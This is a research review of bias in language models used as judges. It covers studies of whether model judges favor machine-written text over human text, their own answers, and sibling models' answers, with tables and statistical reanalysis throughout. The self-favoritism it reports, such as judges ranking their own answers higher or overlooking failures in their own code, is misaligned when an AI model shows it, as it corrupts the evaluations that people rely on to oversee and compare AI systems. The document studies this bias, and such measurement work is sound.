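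Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), who ran the original study, responded in the same journal with *Reply to Yu et al*. They accept that the judges may be reacting to style, but argue that this is still a mistake, because the style of a description is not evidence that the product is better, and that people who write without a model's help lose out either way. On quality, they reply that two of the three sets of human texts are typically the work of experts, since online sellers often hire professionals and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. On efficiency, they argue that if machine writing were simply more effective, the human research assistants should have preferred it as often as the models did. If "effective" instead means effective at persuading AI systems, then the finding is that AI systems are better than people at persuading other AI systems, which is the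 risk they set out to study.

Nobody rated the quality of the human texts separately, so the reply about expert writers relies on what sellers and researchers usually do. For products, though, Yu's second objection is weak whoever wrote the descriptions. If the sellers' prose had been noticeably clumsy, the human assistants would have tended to choose the machine's version, but they chose it only 36% of the time when GPT-4 wrote it and 29% when GPT-3.5 did. For abstracts and films, people did lean toward GPT-4's text, so better writing may explain part of the judges' preference there.

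Much therefore depends on the six people who judged each task, and Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary. Suppose that individual readers differ in how often they choose machine text, with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). The average of six readers then has a standard error of 15/√6, or about 6 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The product gaps of 53 and 37 points would be well above that margin. The 17-point gap on GPT-4's abstracts would be barely above it, and the 12-point gap on GPT-4's film summaries would be below it.

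A smaller mismatch is that the human assistants could say they had no preference, whereas the models had to recommend one item. If no-preference answers count in the total, they lower the share of human choices that favor machine text and make the gap between humans and models look wider than it is.

There is also no single human preference to compare a judge with, so the size of its bias depends on the task and the human readers as much as on the judge. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians ranked GPT-4's answers to medical questions first on average, Meta AI's second and other physicians' last. The order held across regions and levels of experience. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found mixed results that often favored the AI when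 people had a direct choice. In one study it covers, evaluators chose the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time. A model judge that chose the chatbot's answers 79% of the time would look unbiased compared with those evaluators, but heavily biased compared with the assistants who read the product descriptions.

### Later tests with human text

Żatuchin knew of only one other published matrix of the same kind, by Tan and colleagues. The later studies that include human text are mostly medical, and each lacks part of the full design.

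*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) used 35 pairs of German hospital discharge summaries. In each pair, a clinician had written one summary and Qwen3-235B, instructed to match the style of the human summaries, had written the other. Four clinicians and six open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Mistral judged each pair on five criteria. Across the 175 comparisons, the clinicians' consensus favored the human summary 84.6% of the time and Qwen's 7.4%, with ties on the rest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had seen examples of human verdicts and agreed with the clinicians relatively well, favored Qwen's summary 33.7% of the time, although no OpenAI model had written any of the summaries.

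One of the five criteria, labeled "human-written", seems to be about which summary a person wrote, not which was better. That criterion alone can't explain the clinicians' preference for the human summaries, because even if they picked the human summary in all 35 of its comparisons, they must also have picked it in at least 81% of the other 140.

The evidence from Pakull and colleagues is harder to interpret. They swapped the order of the two summaries and counted how often each judge changed its vote. All six judges switched to the model's summary more often than to the human one. Other judges did so more often than Qwen3-235B, the judge that had written the model summaries. Pakull and colleagues conclude that self-recognition is not the main cause and that judges share a preference for the surface features of machine text.

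But position bias could produce the same changes, since a judge that tends to pick the first text will switch to the model's summary when that summary moves into first place. The figures for Mistral's judge fit this explanation well. It switched toward the model's summary on 24% of items and toward the human one on 5%. Its agreement with the clinicians fell by the difference, 19 points, from 52% to 33%, when the human summary moved from first place to second. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and the clinicians is better evidence of a preference for machine text than these switches.

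Nor can the study isolate an own-model preference, because it has only one generator and therefore no verdicts by Qwen3-235B on other models' summaries.

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), local clinicians and five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and DeepSeek-R1, answered questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six other clinicians and five newer models then scored the answers to 524 of the questions, so no model judged its own text. Williams and colleagues estimated how many times higher the odds of a better score were when judge and writer came from the same family, counting people as one family. This odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 2.65 for the clinicians, 1.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.23 for GPT-5, 1.05 for OpenAI's open-weight model and 0.79 for Google's MedGemma. Claude had no ratio because no Claude model had written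 an answer.

The strongest same-family preference here was people's preference for answers written by people. Some of it may be deserved, since Rwandan clinicians know what local clinics can offer, and the scores covered whether an answer fitted the local setting. If it is deserved, judges that don't share it are overlooking a real strength of the human answers, which would count as a bias toward machine text in a comparison with these clinicians. If it is not, the human readers are biased. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a model may disagree with clinicians because the model is closer to the right answer. The definition that Laurito and colleagues use cannot distinguish these cases, because it takes the human choices as the standard.

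The evidence for such a preference is weaker in peer review. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), GPT-4o reviewed papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, some written without an LLM and some with an LLM's help. It rated both kinds substantially higher than human reviewers did, but it did not significantly favor the LLM-aided papers. The gap with human ratings was largest for low-quality papers, and GPT-4o recommended accepting some that people would reject.

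That result shows how the gap between human and model choices can mislead. If LLM-aided papers are weaker on average, a model reviewer that is lenient toward weak papers will exceed the human ratings by more on LLM-aided papers, even if the writing makes no difference to it. The study used one judge and did not compare texts by different known generators, so it can't test for own-model preference. Its null result also concerns whole papers, in which the research matters as well as the prose, whereas Laurito and colleagues showed two versions of the same item.

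Pakull, Williams and their colleagues used only judges from 2025. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers 2026 models with a full matrix but includes no human text.

### How much of the taste is a taste for length?

Models often write more than people do, and judges often favor longer text. Without a word limit, the models' abstracts in Laurito and colleagues' study were two to three times as long as the human ones, so the researchers asked for roughly the same length. They describe no such limit for products or films. On abstracts, the judges still chose GPT-4's text 17 points more often than people did, and GPT-3.5's 11 points more often. Both gaps are smaller than those for products, and some of the product gap may come from length.

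The strongest evidence that length matters comes from a clinical study, *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026), which compared 71 human experts with six models as evaluators of free-text answers. The models strongly favored AI answers over human ones. Neither the models nor the experts could reliably tell which answers came from an AI, so the preference can't depend on correctly identifying the author. The models gave higher scores to longer answers and to those with more varied vocabulary, while the experts did not.

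Two further experiments tested whether length causes the higher scores. In the first, the researchers measured the judge's internal activity and shifted it in the direction that corresponds to wordiness. Based on this intervention, they call verbosity a major cause of the bias. In the second, they shuffled the answers so that each appeared under the wrong question. Long answers kept their high scores even though they no longer answered the question, while short answers lost theirs. If the judge had been rewarding the extra information in long answers, it should have given both lower scores.

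Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues use "self-preference" to mean that AI evaluators prefer AI answers, and they report the effect for the evaluators as a group. A preference for long answers would produce the same result whichever model wrote them, so the result is not evidence that any model singles out its own text.

Some judges favor longer text more than others do. Williams and colleagues told their judges not to let length influence the scores, then measured how much the odds of a better score rose with each standard deviation of extra length. The odds ratio was 1.11 for MedGemma, 1.20 for both the clinicians and GPT-5, 1.98 for OpenAI's open-weight model, 2.57 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length therefore can't explain why a judge like GPT-5 would favor machine text more than people do, but it could explain much of the difference for Claude or Gemini.

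Differences in how strongly judges prefer longer text can also affect the own-model premium. If all judges shared the same preference for length, the premium would not change. But if the models that write the longest texts are also the judges that reward length most, their diagonal cells will rise above the prediction, and the matrix will show an own-model premium even though authorship has no effect on any judge's choices. The five models tested by Laurito and colleagues show no clear sign of this.

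The 2026 models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* do favor their own answers, but the size of that preference had no consistent relationship with answer length. For answers to clinicians' questions, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight, after controlling for the question, judge, generator and order. Yet a judge's extra preference for its own answer was 0.54 places smaller when that answer was twice as long as usual. In simulated consultations with patients, the extra preference was 0.24 to 0.33 places larger when the answer was twice as long.

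## When every candidate is machine-written, do judges favor their own model?

When judges compare only machine-written texts, the evidence for own-model preference is stronger but less consistent. The widest test of recent models found this preference in all eight judges. Other studies found it in fewer than half of their judges, or in none. Much of the disagreement comes from the different standards the studies used to measure judges' choices.

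### How far judges lift their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an online service that answers medical questions. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question and then judged all eight answers. Each judge saw the answers in random order and without names, and was instructed not to guess who had written them. It scored each answer on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst.

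The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. Because all eight judges rank the same answer, its quality cancels out.

Averaged over all judges and questions, the bias was +1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table gives the average places underlying that figure, calculated from the published win rates and biases.

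| Judge | Place from the other judges | Place from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

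Other judges rated the answers by Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro equally highly, but Sol's bias toward its own answers was about four times as large as Gemini's. The size of the bias therefore depends more on the judge than on the quality of its answers.

The average bias slightly overstates how far judges raise their own answers. When Opus moves its own answer up one place, the answer it passes drops one place, so the model that wrote that answer seems to favor itself more by comparison. If judges raise their own answers by d places on average, each judge pushes the other seven down by d/7 on average. The measured bias is then d + d/7, or 8d/7, so a bias of 1.22 means judges raise their own answers by about 1.07 places.

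The published 95% interval, 1.18 to 1.26, is narrow because it covers only the variation between questions, so it gives little idea of how a ninth judge would behave. If we treat the eight judges as a sample of possible judges, the same results give an interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.0. The two GPT judges raise the average considerably, since the other six average only 0.77. OpenAI's models matter more than most here because a review the researchers cite found that they are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

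The preference persisted when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions by overall quality alone, without the five criteria. The bias was 1.26 places, so the judges were not merely rewarding answers that happened to fit the criteria. Dropping the criteria mostly reordered answers of similar quality. Judges made the same choice between two answers 91.5% of the time, but they reproduced the full ranking of eight only 16.1% of the time. The bias did not clearly differ by medical specialty. It ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but randomly shuffling the specialty labels often produced as much variation (p = 0.19).

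On another 200 questions, the researchers labeled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Judges favored their own answers slightly less when they could see the names, by 1.15 places instead of 1.24 (a drop of 0.09, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). Hiding the names therefore does not remove the preference.

Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older and smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. A model whose ratings barely change with the label could still prefer Claude's prose when nobody names the writer.

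### Smaller in conversations, and easy to misread

The eight models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* also played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, with the same Mistral model as the patient. Judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places, about half its size for single answers. It did not change reliably with the length of the conversation (p = 0.17).

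All 32 combinations of judge and length gave a positive bias, but three were too small to distinguish from zero: Opus and Sonnet at two turns, and Qwen 3.8 27B at eight. One possible reason for the smaller bias, which the study did not test, is that the same patient model wrote half the turns in every transcript, so less of the text carries the style of the model under test.

In the consultations, too, win rates were a poor measure of bias. Judges as a group ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's consultations first after two turns and last after eight. Its win rate in its own rankings fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive and fell only from 0.62 to 0.41 places. Claude Opus 5's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4% over the same turns, although it always scored its own consultations lower than the other judges did.

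### Is the judge right about its own answer?

Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but not for differences in the judges' skill. If Sol understands a question better than the other judges do, its answer may deserve the high rank that only Sol gives it. Distinguishing better judgment from self-preference requires an outside standard. The researchers planned a blinded review by physicians but had not completed it when they published.

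Questions with checkable answers provide such a standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 math problems, the multiple-choice factual knowledge test MMLU, and programming tasks graded by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

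The better a model was at a task, the more often it voted for its own answer, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Many of these votes were justified. Chen and colleagues measured how many by keeping only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself in such a pair on the math problems, it was right 96.6% of the time.

When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still voted for it 86% of the time on math and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models generally voted for their own wrong answers at a higher rate than weaker ones did, although this situation came up less often because they made fewer mistakes.

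A judge can be right in most of its votes for itself and still usually choose its own answer when that answer is wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs, each with exactly one correct answer, and its own is correct in 90. It votes for itself in 88 of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the other 10. Of its 96 votes for itself, 88 (92%) are correct, yet it chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. Its net bias is the number of votes it casts for itself minus the number of pairs in which its answer is correct, which is 96 − 90, or 6 points.

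Those 8 bad votes may still reflect poor judging and not favoritism.

### Votes for other models' mistakes

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this possibility with a control. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, the researchers found other models whose answers were also worse than that rival's. They then had the judge compare those answers with the same rival. The measure is

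excess = probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for another model's worse answer

The excess is about zero if a judge is only bad at judging, and positive if it favors its own model. The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The table gives some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

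| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Excess | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, math | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 | 123 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Across 37,448 queries, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The 89.6% is less dramatic than it sounds, because a judge that chose at random would vote for its own worse answer half the time, so a starting rate of around 50% was never good evidence of favoritism. The control mainly replaces an implicit baseline of zero with a realistic one.

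Much of the remaining preference comes from the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 19 to 20 points on both math and MMLU, and Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23 points on MMLU. Because strong models make few mistakes, these figures are based on few questions, only 20 for Qwen on math.

The control is imperfect because two answers can be wrong in different ways, and the judge may find one mistake easier to spot. Repeating the analysis with only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's gave similar results, with larger margins of error. If some of the other models came from the judge's family, the control would also subtract any preference the judge has for that family. On open-ended tasks, language models decided which answer was worse, so the result for GPT-4's summaries, for example, depends on GPT-5.2's judgments.

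The control also changes how we should read attempts to reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict, and least often when they reasoned at length. With the control, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was inconsistent, and for Qwen models the excess sometimes grew. Both results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a judge find errors in any answer. The judge would then vote less often for wrong answers, both its own and those of other models, and the excess could grow or shrink.

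Human preferences are another possible standard, and they also work for open-ended requests. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of model answers in seven languages. Twelve models judged the same pairs. The study checked whether each judge favored answers from its own model or family more than the human annotators and a set of control judges did. The judge did so in nine of the twelve related pairings of judge and generator.

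This is the best evidence that better quality doesn't fully explain why judges prefer answers from their own model or its relatives, though it depends on the annotators being a fair standard. The count also combines the judge's own model with its relatives, so it doesn't show how much of the preference is for the judge's own model.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another way to control for differences in quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, 20 models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

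Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal answers by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they gave the judge pairs of equal answers that both came from other models, chose one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. The bias is the difference between the two rates.

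LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

The study's totals of eight positive biases, nine negative ones and three close to zero include judges that were poor at telling better answers from worse ones. When the researchers gave every model pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, seven models picked the better answer less than 80% of the time. The paper calls the biases of those seven practically meaningless. Without them, six judges favor their own answers, five favor others' answers and two have biases close to zero.

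The baseline shows what went wrong with some of the seven. The paper's calculation includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, one of the two entries counts. If it picks different answers, neither does. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. DeepSeek-R1 had a baseline of 0.105, so it was consistent on about 21% of pairs and reversed itself on the other 79%. A reversal rate that high suggests that the judge mostly chooses by position.

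A more serious consequence is that the baseline does not cancel general preferences, such as one for long answers, as the researchers intended. A judge that always picks the longer answer has the same baseline, 0.5, as one that always picks the shorter answer, because both are perfectly consistent. If the first judge also writes long answers, it will show a large positive bias, although it would choose any other model's long answers just as readily. A judge that likes long answers but writes short ones will show a negative bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be such a judge, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

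Matching answers by score should reduce this problem, since paired answers are supposed to be equally appealing. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the largest gap at which the study treats two answers as equal. Three human experts who sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality agreed with the automatic matching on 79.8% of pairs. The answers for this check were chosen to be hard cases, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher, but some of the matched pairs are probably still unequal.

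Testing whether LongCat favors itself would require showing the same pairs to the other judges. If they also chose LongCat's answers 74% of the time, the preference would be shared. The 20 models produced all the answers needed for this comparison, but the study's measure doesn't check one judge's verdicts against another's.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in four judges with large positive values. They had each judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than give scores, and took the majority. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat. The reduction is consistent with an overall impression of style driving the choices, since separate decisions should weaken its effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly larger.

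### Where the preference shrinks or disappears

If models prefer their own writing, they might also resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on requests with rules that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected drafts that broke a rule and found, for each, a small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another rule. The program, not a model, confirmed that each edit worked.

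The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with its own writing still in the history. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither was told that the program had approved the edit. A model that favored its own text would reject more good edits than the model from the other family.

GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B did not favor their own drafts. Across 85 drafts, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits, while models that had not written it rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). When models rejected edits to their own drafts, they almost always cited a flaw in the edit. Only one of the 39 rejections expressed a mere preference for the original.

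The gap is hard to interpret because outsiders differed widely in strictness. All four writers rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits to their own drafts, while the outsiders' rates ranged from 8.8% on GPT's drafts to 43.6% on Llama's. Llama's rejection rate was 28 points lower than the outsiders' mostly because its drafts went to strict outsiders. Having all the other models decide on every edit would have averaged out these differences in strictness. Guey and Bougault conclude that they cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test the strongest models.

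*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for risks to children that uses pass-or-fail grades, also found little favoritism. Strong models graded answers that included some from their own families. If the judges were lenient toward their own families, each should have recorded a lower failure rate for its family's answers than for others, but the researchers saw no strong pattern of this kind. The method of grading also had little effect on the comparison between models, relative to the variation between repeated runs.

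Pass-or-fail grading would hide a moderate preference, because a judge that slightly prefers its own model's style will change its verdict only on answers close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. In a ranking, even a small preference can move an answer past a competitor. In the medical study, five of the eight generators had average ranks between 3.4 and 4.6, so a slight preference could easily change their order.

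Tasks also differ in how much room they leave for taste. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlling for bad judging eliminated 99% of the self-preference on math problems, 83% on translation, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about common misconceptions. Mikhailov and colleagues found self-preference mainly in judgments of overall quality and naturalness. On safety, where the two answers were usually equally harmless, the human annotators called 94.6% of the pairs a tie.

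Judges can favor their own answers even when correctness can be checked. On MMLU, where every question has one correct option, seven of eleven judges still showed a statistically significant preference for their own wrong answers. One proposed reason is that training may lead models to prefer particular styles of persuasion, which would affect how convincing they find the explanation accompanying an answer.

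### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. In the medical study, all eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did. Judged by win rate alone, however, six would appear biased toward themselves and two, the Qwen models, biased against themselves, because their win rates were below 50%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* reports a mixture of positive and negative biases among its 20 judges. Its measure matches by quality, which makes it better than a plain win rate, but it also leaves out other judges' assessments. The mixture is therefore compatible with a general tendency toward self-preference.

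Differences in how the studies measured preference cannot explain why the matrices of Laurito and colleagues showed so little own-model preference. Those matrices, like the medical study, compare judges on the same text, and the medical study's results convert easily to the same scale. Its eight win rates average 65%, compared with about 50% if no judge favored itself, which is an own-model advantage of 15 percentage points. Żatuchin's upper bound for the three older matrices together was about 4 points.

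The higher base rates in those matrices explain only part of the gap. An advantage that raises a share from 50% to 65% would raise a share of 78%, which was typical in the product test, by about 9 points to 87%. The upper bound for products was 5 points, so if the older judges had favored themselves as strongly as the newer ones, those matrices should have shown it.

One possible explanation is the age of the models. Laurito and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, while those in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* date from 2026. Qiu and colleagues found that models grew more different from one another over this period, which would make it easier for newer judges to single out their own model's text. In the comparison of votes for wrong answers, larger models also tended to keep more of their self-preference than smaller ones.

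But the two studies also differ in almost everything else. One used short descriptions in which all the generators worked from the same facts, and the other used long medical answers in which each model chose what to include. A model favors certain tests and guidelines when it answers, and it is likely to favor the same ones when it judges. It would then prefer its own answers for their content, even if it had no preference for its own prose. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which examined what influences self-preference, found that style matters too.

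We can conclude little from comparing separate studies of different model generations, as results for Anthropic's models show. Of 20 judges tested on everyday requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. Its successor, Sonnet 5, ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than other judges did. The model, task and measure all differed between the two results, and any of them could explain the reversal. Separating their effects would require a single study in which old and new models answer the same questions and every model judges every answer.

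## Do judges favor sibling models as much as themselves?

In the studies that measured both, judges favored their siblings' text nearly as much as their own. The preference for siblings differs between families, though, and on some tasks it disappears or reverses.

The simplest way to isolate favoritism toward sibling models is to never have judges evaluate their own text. Any extra favor they show their own family must then be favor for siblings.

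### Four families that never judged their own answers

Awuni and colleagues tested four model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. They took 194 prompts from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests and used one answer per family for each prompt. One judge from each family then compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. They left out a fifth family, Falcon, partly because its judge called 88.5% of comparisons a tie, against 3.4% for the others. They had set the rules for excluding a family before calculating any preference.

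The table gives the share of support that each family's answers received, first from the family's own judge and then from the other three judges. The lift is the difference in percentage points, calculated before rounding. The last column gives the lift from a second run with different judges.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift | Lift in the second run |
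|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +11.5 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | +8.3 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +3.7 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +3.1 |

The average lift was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). In the main run, all four lifts were above zero, although the lower end of Llama's interval was 0.7 points.

A Gemma judge might still be better than the others at noticing when a Gemma answer is good. To test this, three researchers labeled 400 pairs without knowing where the answers came from. Awuni and colleagues discarded one researcher's labels before the analysis because they barely matched the other two's. The remaining two researchers agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be used.

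On those pairs, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.370. If the judges were responding to real quality, controlling for the human verdict should have shrunk this effect, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. The two people gave the same label to only 66.5% of the 400 pairs, so their labels are noisy and can account for only part of a difference in quality. Controlling for answer length, each family's general strength and similarity of style did not shrink the effect either. The style measure captured broad similarity and would have missed habits such as bullet lists or hedging.

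The main run used judges with weights compressed to 4 bits. The second run used 16-bit judges, which the researchers call full precision, and had an average lift of 6.6 points. This is close to the main run's 6.7 partly by coincidence, because the second run also replaced each family's larger judge with its smaller one and used only 66 prompts. Compressed versions of the smaller judges had a lift of 4.6 points. In the second run, the lifts for Qwen and Llama were too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

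Both runs used the same answers, and Awuni and colleagues do not specify whether each family's larger or smaller model wrote them. If one of the two wrote them all, the judges in one run were scoring their own model's text, which the design was meant to avoid, and the lift from that run would include own-model preference.

The size of the lift also depends on the analysis. Across 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and ways of treating ties, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen from the judges cut the average from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1.

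The main significance test gave p = 0.0002, but it worked at the level of prompts. It therefore shows that these four families would probably favor their siblings on new prompts, but it is weaker evidence about other families. Another test shuffled the family labels, and the true labels produced a larger lift than 96.2% of the shuffles. Four judges can be paired with four families in only 24 ways, so this is about the strongest result the test could give.

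Awuni and colleagues also counted how often the choice of judges changed the winner. They compared a balanced panel of all four families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). This figure reflects every effect of changing the panel, including judges' inconsistency, so family preference accounts for only some of it. A panel of Gemma judges alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma tended to choose the answer presented first. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed the winner in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons.

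### How close siblings come to the judge's own text

Awuni's design cannot compare siblings with the judge's own model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* allows a rough comparison for medical answers, where judges gave an average of 1.22 places of extra favor to their own answer and 1.27 to the two answers from their family.

The researchers caution that their design cannot separate the two preferences, and that doing so would require more models per family and repeated answers from each model. The rough estimate given earlier is not in the paper but follows from the two averages.

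Let *own* be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, compared with the six judges from other families, and let *sibling* be the same figure for its sibling's answer. The family average is the mean of the two:

(own + sibling) / 2 = 1.27, so own + sibling = 2.54

In the first average, the seven other judges include the sibling, which also raises the answer. This lifts the average of the seven by one seventh of *sibling*, so

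own − sibling/7 = 1.22

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8/7 × *sibling* = 1.32, so *sibling* is about 1.2 places and *own* about 1.4. This calculation assumes that both averages weight every judge and answer equally. That fits the paper's description, although the paper gives no formula for the family average.

Both figures, like the 1.22, are slightly inflated because raising some answers pushes the others down. Correcting for this gives about 1.07 places for the judge's own answer and 0.84 for its sibling's, still a gap of 0.23. If the two published averages were at opposite ends of their 95% intervals, the gap would be either 0.10 or 0.36. Those intervals reflect only the variation between questions. The two GPT judges, which had by far the strongest own-model preference, may also account for much of the sibling preference.

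Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured judges' preference for their own text and their preference for sibling models' text separately in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve judges from five families decided whether an answer met each item on a list of criteria. A program could check whether the criteria were met on two of the three benchmarks, one made up of instructions such as "no commas" and the other of 177 coding problems with 5,685 tests. The third benchmark contained 5,000 medical conversations, and the majority vote of five judges set the standard.

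Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by its rate for answers from other model families, then did the same for its siblings' answers alone. A ratio of 1 means no favoritism, and a ratio of 2 means the judge overlooks failures twice as often as it does for unrelated models.

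Across the 12 judges and three benchmarks, the own-answer ratio was higher than the sibling ratio in 19 cases, lower in 15, and equal in two. The table shows the three families with exactly two models each.

| Judge | Code: own | Code: sibling's | Medical: own | Medical: sibling's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
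| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

GPT-5 and its sibling GPT-oss-120B were both more lenient toward GPT-5's code. This looks like GPT-5 favoring itself and GPT-oss-120B favoring its sibling, but a likely reason is that GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot, which would affect any judge. The majority vote of five judges, one from each family, supports this explanation. It overlooked failures in GPT-5's code 4.18 times as often as in code from other families, and any majority includes at least two judges with no connection to OpenAI.

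In a family of two, a further calculation removes this effect. Suppose that the rate at which a judge overlooks failures is the product of three things: the judge's general leniency, how hard the writer's mistakes are to spot, and an own-model factor that applies only when the judge wrote the answer. Multiplying the two own-answer ratios and dividing by the product of the two sibling ratios cancels leniency and difficulty, and leaves the own-model factor squared. For the two OpenAI models on code, this gives

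(20.15 × 5.97) / (11.91 × 8.95) = 1.13

The square root is 1.06, so these judges overlooked failures in their own code only about 6% more often than failures in a sibling's code of equal difficulty. The same calculation gives 5% for Claude and 4% for Llama. On the medical conversations, the figures are 1% for OpenAI and Llama and 2% for Claude. These estimates come from rounded ratios and have no margins of error, but in all six, judges favored their own model only slightly more than its sibling.

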